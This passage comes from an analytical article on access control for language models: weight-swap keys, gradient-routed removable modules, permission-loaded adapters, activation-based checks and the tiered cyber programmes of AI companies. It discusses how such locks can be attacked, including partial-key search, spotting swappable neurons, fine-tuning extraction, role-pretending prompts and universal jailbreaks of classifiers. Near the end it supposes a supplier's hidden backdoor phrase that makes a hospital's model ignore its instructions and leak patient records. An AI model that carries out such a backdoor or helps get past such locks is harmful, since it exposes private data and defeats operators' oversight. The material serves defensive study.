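The first was Spanish. After the second stage, the keyed 650M model predicted Spanish text much better than before and English text about as well as before. The public model's Spanish didn't improve. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the keyed model continued in Spanish with "one of the cities in the province of Madrid", while the public model repeated fragments of the prompt. A test with Portuguese gave similar results.

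The second was instruction following. A larger language model judged the answers, and the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% while the public model's fell to about 15%. The two figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the two models directly. If so, the drop to 15% doesn't show whether the public model got worse.

The third was a set of 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. In the test, the model had to predict one of these attributes from the other three. The keyed 180M model learned the set perfectly, and the public model scored zero throughout.

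The same method can provide several levels of access. A 180M-parameter model with three separate keys learned German, Turkish and Spanish one after another, and each level kept the languages of the levels below it. The public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005.

### The cost of training and the size of the key

Running both arrangements on every batch, as El Feghali and colleagues did for their main 180M and 650M models, roughly doubles the computation in the first stage. In a separate set of 180M models, they ran the keyed arrangement on only one batch in 20. This added about 5% to the computation, and the keyed model was nearly as good, but the 5% figure comes only from the smaller size. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

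The key for the 650M model would take up 12.71 KiB in the most compact encoding. A LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, is much larger. An adapter with 1% of the model's parameters learned Spanish about as well as the keyed 180M model. For the 650M model, an adapter also with 1% of the parameters takes up 11 MiB, 859 times as much as the key.

This saving is less useful than the ratio makes it look, because 11 MiB is already a small download. The more interesting difference is that the key contains only positions, whereas an adapter contains learned values. Everything the keyed model has learned is therefore already in the file that the public downloads.

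### Attacks on the swaps

A 12.71 KiB key has about 104,000 bits, compared with about 150 for SudoLM's, so guessing it blindly is infeasible. El Feghali and colleagues also tested attackers who know part of the key. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps to the 180M model, drawing 100 subsets of each size, and tested its recall of the biographical facts. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. The tests on backdoor triggers suggest that a prompt key may work even when much less of it is correct.

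El Feghali and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of a cryptographic secret, but their test measured only whether the model produced the right words. The model's loss could start to improve before the words are right, and an attacker would watch the loss. The attacker wouldn't need private data, because the keyed arrangement also predicts English well, so any English text could serve as a test. It is unknown whether the loss gives useful guidance far from the right key. El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the swaps among the attacks they haven't tried, and offer no proof of security.

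An attacker can also partly identify the swappable neurons, because their weights tend to be smaller than those of their neighbours after the second stage. An attacker who knew how many there were, and picked that many units with the smallest weights, correctly identified about 54% of them (an F1 score of about 54%). The attacker would still have to work out which unit swaps with which, but this narrows the search, and a better detector would narrow it further.

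### Does this beat a password lock?

The central claim for Tiered Language Models is that they resist fine-tuning, which easily removes password locks. El Feghali and colleagues tested this by letting an attacker fine-tune the public model on half of the 400 biographies. After 100 passes, the model recalled the attacker's half perfectly and none of the other half. They call this a sharp contrast with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

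The two results aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt and colleagues locked skills, while the biographies are independent random facts. Solving one programming problem well takes much the same ability as solving the next, so training on the first can bring back the ability to solve the second. Learning that Alice is a doctor who swims doesn't help a model answer questions about Bob, and the model can memorise her details without changing whatever it has stored about him. The way the facts were drawn makes recovery even less likely. No two people share a profession, hobby or salary, so every such answer in the attacker's half is wrong for everyone in the other half. A model that had never seen any of the biographies inevitably scored zero on that half too.

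The result is still some evidence against a leak. The attacker's half can't reveal the other half, so any correct answers on the other half would have been clear evidence of a leak, and there were none. The locked model also learned the attacker's half about as fast as models that had never seen it. It might have learned faster if the hidden facts had been easy to recover. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes weights gradually, and small changes are unlikely to have the same effect as moving neurons between layers. A password lock, in contrast, can depend on a small internal switch.

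Two experiments would give a fairer comparison. One is to put the same biographies behind a password and repeat the attack. The other is to fine-tune the public model on a small amount of Spanish and see whether it learns faster than the same model did before the second stage. El Feghali and colleagues had the models for the second experiment but report extraction attacks only on the biographies. Without such tests, the evidence supports only the claim that the swaps hid individual facts from one fine-tuning attack on a 180M model.

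### Putting an ability in a removable module

In data filtering, the developer leaves out all texts on a sensitive subject so that the model never learns it. This is hard to undo, but serving five groups of users with different permissions requires five models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that aims to get the same result from one training run.

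Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The layer outputs the sum of the core's output and the outputs of any modules that are switched on. Each training text has a subject label, which determines which blocks process the text and which weights are updated.

A batch of virology papers, for instance, passes through the core and the virology module, with the other modules off. The virology module learns from every such batch, but the core and the rest of the shared network learn from only about half. The shared network learns from every batch of general text. In a fifth of those batches, a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without modules. The developer can later remove the model's virology ability by leaving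 out the virology module.

For the main test, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added 160 million tokens split equally between virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They included the general papers as a control, because otherwise a model might do badly on virology papers just because it had never seen the format of a scientific article.

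They score a model by how much training an ordinary model needs to match it. A score of 0.77 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 77% of its training. The score should be near 1 for general text and for the subjects a user may access, and low for other subjects.

On all of these measures, the 800M GRAM model came close to five separately filtered models, for a fifth of the training cost. The report gives exact figures for a smaller experiment, in which models with 26 million parameters learned to write children's stories and the "sensitive" subjects were topics such as alien encounters:

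| Method | Other stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the results after an attacker fine-tuned the model on 128 examples of each removed topic. The filtered model had never seen those topics, so all of its improvement was new learning. GRAM improved by the same amount, so there is no sign that its shared weights kept much more recoverable knowledge. The unlearned model recovered almost fully. In the 800M experiment, where the attacker had about half a million tokens on each subject, GRAM again resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning.

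Even so, 0.77 is a high score for a removed topic. One reason is that a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story, and no method can remove that language without ruining the model. Another is that the shared network learns something from the sensitive batches. In a further test on the stories, letting the shared network learn from all of them instead of none raised the score from 0.88 to 1.04 on permitted topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed ones.

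LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM at 800M, which suggests that keeping the sensitive data away from most of the weights matters more than the details of the routing. But switching on all four of GRAM's modules together didn't affect its performance in virology, whereas combining adapters usually made them worse. GRAM's four modules can therefore provide 16 sets of permissions.

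GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those methods treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the main model learns from it. In GRAM, every module is active for unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of the knowledge from the unlabelled papers, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

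### Larger models

GRAM stayed close to data filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with proportionately more data for the larger models. Scores on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while scores on general text stayed near those of an ordinary model. This is probably because a small model mostly learns grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model learns more that is specific to virology, so it misses more if it never sees virology papers.

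The models also became harder to restore by fine-tuning, but this is partly due to the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which is about a fifth of what the 50M model saw on each subject in training but only 0.2% of what the 5B model saw. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited attacker and that more data should partly restore even a filtered model.

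The results for the largest models are the least certain, because those at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology when virology was permitted, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure. All the scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a dangerous task. The researchers also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

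### Hiding an ability or withholding it

Tiered Language Models hide an ability in weights that everyone can download, so an attacker who breaks the lock gets the whole ability. With GRAM, a developer can delete the virology module before publishing the model, which removes the weights that carry most of the virology ability. An attacker then has little to unlock and has to teach the model virology, much as they would with a filtered model.

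GRAM provides this protection only if the developer deletes the module. If a published file still contained it, anyone could switch it on. On a server that holds all the modules, an ordinary permission check determines which ones to use. Privileged users who run the model themselves could receive the module as a file. In the 800M-parameter model, the module has 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes each, so it is a much larger key than a list of swaps.

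Keeping part of a model secret isn't enough by itself, because the protection depends on whether the published weights ever learned from the sensitive data. Zeng and Lu's adapter key is also a file the owner can withhold, but the ability it restores stays in the shared BERT model. The weights that Wang, Ma and colleagues remove are a middle case, because they matter a great deal to the model but were trained together with the weights that remain.

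El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding weights undermines open release and prevents outsiders from studying the model. Their own lock has much the same drawback, since a researcher without the key can download the published weights but can't run the private model or see how it works.

Their training method would also let an owner withhold the ability rather than hide it. The second stage changes only the swappable 5% of the weights. An owner could publish the model from before that stage, which had seen no private data, and send members the swaps and the new values of those weights. For the 650M model, the values would take about 65 megabytes at two bytes each. Members would have a larger file to keep secret, but the public model would contain none of the private material for an attacker to find.

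## When is a key better than separate models or a check on the server?

An operator who wants to give some users more than others has four main options. It can run a separate model for each group, train one model that responds to a key, load adapters onto a shared model according to each user's permissions, or put identity checks and filters in front of an ordinary model. They compare roughly like this:

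| | Separate models | One keyed model | Adapters loaded by permission | Identity checks and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One model to train and run per group | One model, plus the training that adds the lock | One model, plus a small file per subject | One model, plus a filter on each request |
| What a restricted user might extract | Little, if their model never saw the restricted material | The whole ability, if they get past the lock | Little, if only the adapters learned the restricted material | The whole ability, if they get past the filter |
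| Cancelling one person's access | Change one account | Retrain the model if members share the key | Change one account | Change one account |
| Adding a third tier | Train and run another model | Usually retrain | Train another adapter | Write another rule, and perhaps train a filter |
| Offline use or released weights | Works | Works, but fine-tuning can often remove the lock | Works, if members get the adapters as files | Doesn't work |

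Zeng and Lu wanted to avoid using a second model, but another copy of their BERT classifier would take up only about 436 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. For large language models, the resources needed to train and run separate models are a serious obstacle. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a gold standard for access control, but each new set of permissions requires another training run, and the operator has to keep every model running even if few people use it.

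Training one model without the sensitive material and then fine-tuning a full copy for each subject takes less compute than training a separate model for each. In the 800M-parameter experiment of Roland and colleagues, this did about as well as five separately filtered models, with the training compute of one. The operator would still have to serve five copies.

A third access level is awkward to add to a keyed model because the owner usually has to plan it in advance. El Feghali and colleagues trained their three-level model with all three keys from the start. Each of its levels also includes everything in the levels below, which suits security clearances but not two departments that mustn't see each other's files.

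### Loading adapters by permission

AdapterSwap, a 2024 system, keeps a separate LoRA adapter for each domain of knowledge. A retriever picks adapters for each question. According to El Feghali and colleagues, the system controls access by limiting which adapters the retriever can use.

Suppose a company has adapters for personnel, finance, legal, sales and research. When a lawyer moves to finance, an administrator changes one entry in a table without retraining any adapter. Reclassifying documents is harder. If some of the legal department's contracts are later restricted to finance, the company has to retrain the legal adapter without them, because it has already learned them. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that adapters for each permission are expensive to train and scale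 poorly when permissions change.

Some people also need knowledge from several departments. The company could add those departments' adapters together, but this usually made them worse in tests by Roland and colleagues. Or it could train one adapter for every combination of departments, which would mean 31 adapters for five departments.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AAAC, requires no training. It runs sample questions for each department through a language model and averages the activations at each question's last token to get one reference point per department. When a user asks a question, the server measures how far its activations are from the reference point for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the server shifts the activations towards the user's own department and away from the others. Adding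 a department requires only a new reference point and new thresholds.

On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, AAAC made answers 10% to 25% slower. With AAAC, prompts in which the user pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the access rules were only in the system prompt and about 90% when there were no rules. That is a large improvement but still weak protection for confidential facts, because a user who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had an independent 9% chance.

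AAAC also assumes that nobody steals a login. Adapter loading depends on the same assumption, because in both systems the server has to identify the user before it can apply the right permissions.

### What AI companies do in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI run large programmes of this kind for computer security. A request to write an exploit for a known flaw may come from someone testing their own systems or from a criminal, so the companies try to find out who is asking.

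Anthropic first used a separate model. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched in April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations, but did not release it generally. In June it switched to a shared model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

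Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When they detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. As with a password-locked model, the user gets a weaker answer, but here it comes from a model that really is weaker, and the user is told about the switch.

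Mythos 5 came with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Adding tiers like these doesn't require changing the model's weights.

The ability is still in the model that everybody queries, so this arrangement relies on the classifiers. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

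Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations for work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing critical infrastructure and allows up to 25 users. On business plans, an administrator assigns access to particular roles or workspaces.

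OpenAI combines filters with separately trained models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) describes plans to expand the company's programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned to refuse less and do more security work.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. In its examples, the default model wouldn't write an exploit for a published flaw, but the same model wrote one for a verified user. That user still couldn't get it to attack a live website, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool to do so. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so the default model probably has most of the same ability. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber is therefore a separate model, but not the gold standard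 that Roland and colleagues have in mind.

Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme has offered general models with adjusted safeguards in Daybreak Blue and specially trained security models in Daybreak Red. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it blocked exploit creation at first and planned to allow it later for trusted Daybreak users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

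Neither company mentions a secret phrase, a keyed adapter or rearranged weights in its descriptions of these programmes, and no AI company is publicly known to control access this way. A company could still be doing so without saying it, since an operator whose server added a secret phrase would have good reason not to disclose it.

### One leak among 1,000 members

If 1,000 privileged users of a hosted service all type the same secret phrase and one of them posts it on a public forum, the operator can make the server reject the phrase. But that also locks out the other 999 users until the operator retrains the model with a new phrase.

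If each member has a personal login and only the server knows the phrase, the operator can cancel a leaked login without affecting the other 999 members. The result would be the same if the server loaded an adapter, switched off a filter or chose a different model after checking the login. In a hosted service, revocation depends on how the operator designs its logins, and a key inside the model doesn't improve it.

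Leaks are also likely in a group this large. If each member had a 0.1% chance of leaking the phrase in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. For a group of 75, which is the limit for one organisation's Red Team Access, the chance would be 7%.

Unlike a phrase that a model learned in training, an API key can be set to expire, and Anthropic uses this to limit the damage from theft. Until 15 December 2026, the Defense Access tier of its developer platform allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it allows none. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, even if nobody noticed the theft. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends a system in which a program proves its identity and receives a temporary credential.

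None of this stops a member who keeps their login and sells the model's answers. The operator has to detect the resale from usage, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

### Does a key add anything on a server?

The strongest objection to prompt keys on hosted services is that an operator who can verify users can also route their requests accordingly, so the model doesn't need to recognise which users have access.

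The model's other task is to recognise the target domain, and a filter can do that too. For example, the operator could train a small classifier to tell government text from telephone transcripts, using the same unlabelled texts that UNTL requires. The operator could then tell restricted users that transcripts are for members only, which is more honest than giving them a wrong label. Members would get the full accuracy of an unlocked model instead of losing about five points on the target domain, as they did with Zeng and Lu's secret sentence. To move the boundary, the operator would only have to retrain the classifier. For an ordinary paid service, this objection seems right.

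The best argument for a lock inside the model is that it can act as a second barrier when the filter fails. Figures from OpenAI's August release support the general idea. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber safeguards around that model, but the response rate rose only to 2%. The specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. Most of the refusals therefore seem to come from the model's own training, though some outer filtering may remain, since OpenAI mentions tailored safeguards. These refusals also don't depend on a key, and the figures don't show how well they would hold up against someone trying to get around them.

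A key adds protection to a server check only if the key still works when the check fails. If an engineer accidentally connected public traffic straight to a keyed model, the requests would lack the secret phrase and the model would still refuse them. But the key wouldn't stop a thief who used a member's login, because the server would add the phrase to the thief's requests.

Disguised inputs are an intermediate case. Suppose the filter misses 1% of forbidden requests and the lock fails on 5%. One forbidden request in 2,000 gets past both if the failures are independent, but one in 100 does if every request that gets past the filter also gets past the lock. An image redrawn to look like the source domain could well get past both.

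### When the model runs on the customer's machine

A server can't check anyone's identity when the model runs on the customer's own computers, but a lock inside the model stays with the weights. El Feghali and colleagues point out this limit of server checks for released weights, and add that organisations handling private data may need to run their own models. OpenAI warns that its most permissive models may come with limits where it can see less about the user, such as on third-party platforms or when it can't keep records of requests.

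But if the seller knows at delivery which customers are privileged, it is safer to send the others a model without the ability, either a filtered model or one with the relevant module deleted.

A key makes more sense when the seller doesn't yet know who will pay. A manufacturer could install the same model on 10,000 devices and later sell an upgrade as a short code, so buyers wouldn't have to download another model. The code could be small even for a very large model. For one with 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a list of swaps would take up 266 KiB, compared with 1.9 GiB for an adapter, though they haven't trained a model near that size.

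A key suits an ability that is worth money but not dangerous. Some customers will remove the lock, and the seller will lose some sales. The seller also can't revoke access on a machine that never connects to the internet, whether the customer has a secret prompt, an adapter or a separate model.

### When the supplier keeps the key

All these arrangements assume that the supplier is honest. Zeng and Lu warn that a malicious supplier could use a hidden backdoor to extract private information. They don't explain how, but suppose a hospital buys a language model, fine-tunes it on patient records and puts it on its website with instructions not to reveal the records. The supplier could visit the website as an ordinary user and type a secret phrase that makes the model ignore those instructions.

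The hospital's fine-tuning might not remove such a backdoor. In the NTLBench tests on images, ordinary fine-tuning on source data barely weakened most locks, and the hospital would have no reason to train the model on prompts containing the phrase.

A prompt key is the most dangerous kind for a buyer who runs the model, because the supplier can use it through any text box. The supplier would need access to the buyer's machines to use an adapter key or a weight key. If the supplier hosts the model, it hardly needs a hidden key, since it can give testers one model and other users another.

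Testing a model without its key shows only how it behaves without the key. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 requests and sees no harmful answers. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.03%, but only for requests like those in the test. A supplier who knows the secret phrase can send a request that contains it, which the test left out. Running ten times as many tests would barely help, because the chance of typing a long random phrase by accident would still be close to zero.

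Hidden failure is easier to notice than hidden behaviour, because a buyer with examples from the target domain would see that a UNTL model does badly on them. The buyer might become suspicious because the model gives nearly all of them the same label, but could also mistake the poor performance for an ordinary weakness and pay the supplier for an "improved" version that is the same model with the key.

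A low score on a safety evaluation doesn't show the most a model can do. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced security requests, while a version built on it responded to 95%. The second figure measures how often that version was willing to respond, not how often it succeeded, and OpenAI also trained it to be more capable. Even so, evaluators should ask for the most permissive version that any user will get, along with every key the supplier knows of.

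The hospital can't confirm that the supplier has disclosed every key. If it has the weights, it can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and check whether the model improves much more than a comparable one, which would suggest a hidden skill. It can also run a trigger scanner, though Microsoft's scanner missed some backdoored models. If the hospital can only query the model, it has to rely on evidence about how the supplier trained it. The hospital can also protect itself by keeping patient records out of the training data and storing them in an ordinary database that checks who may read them.
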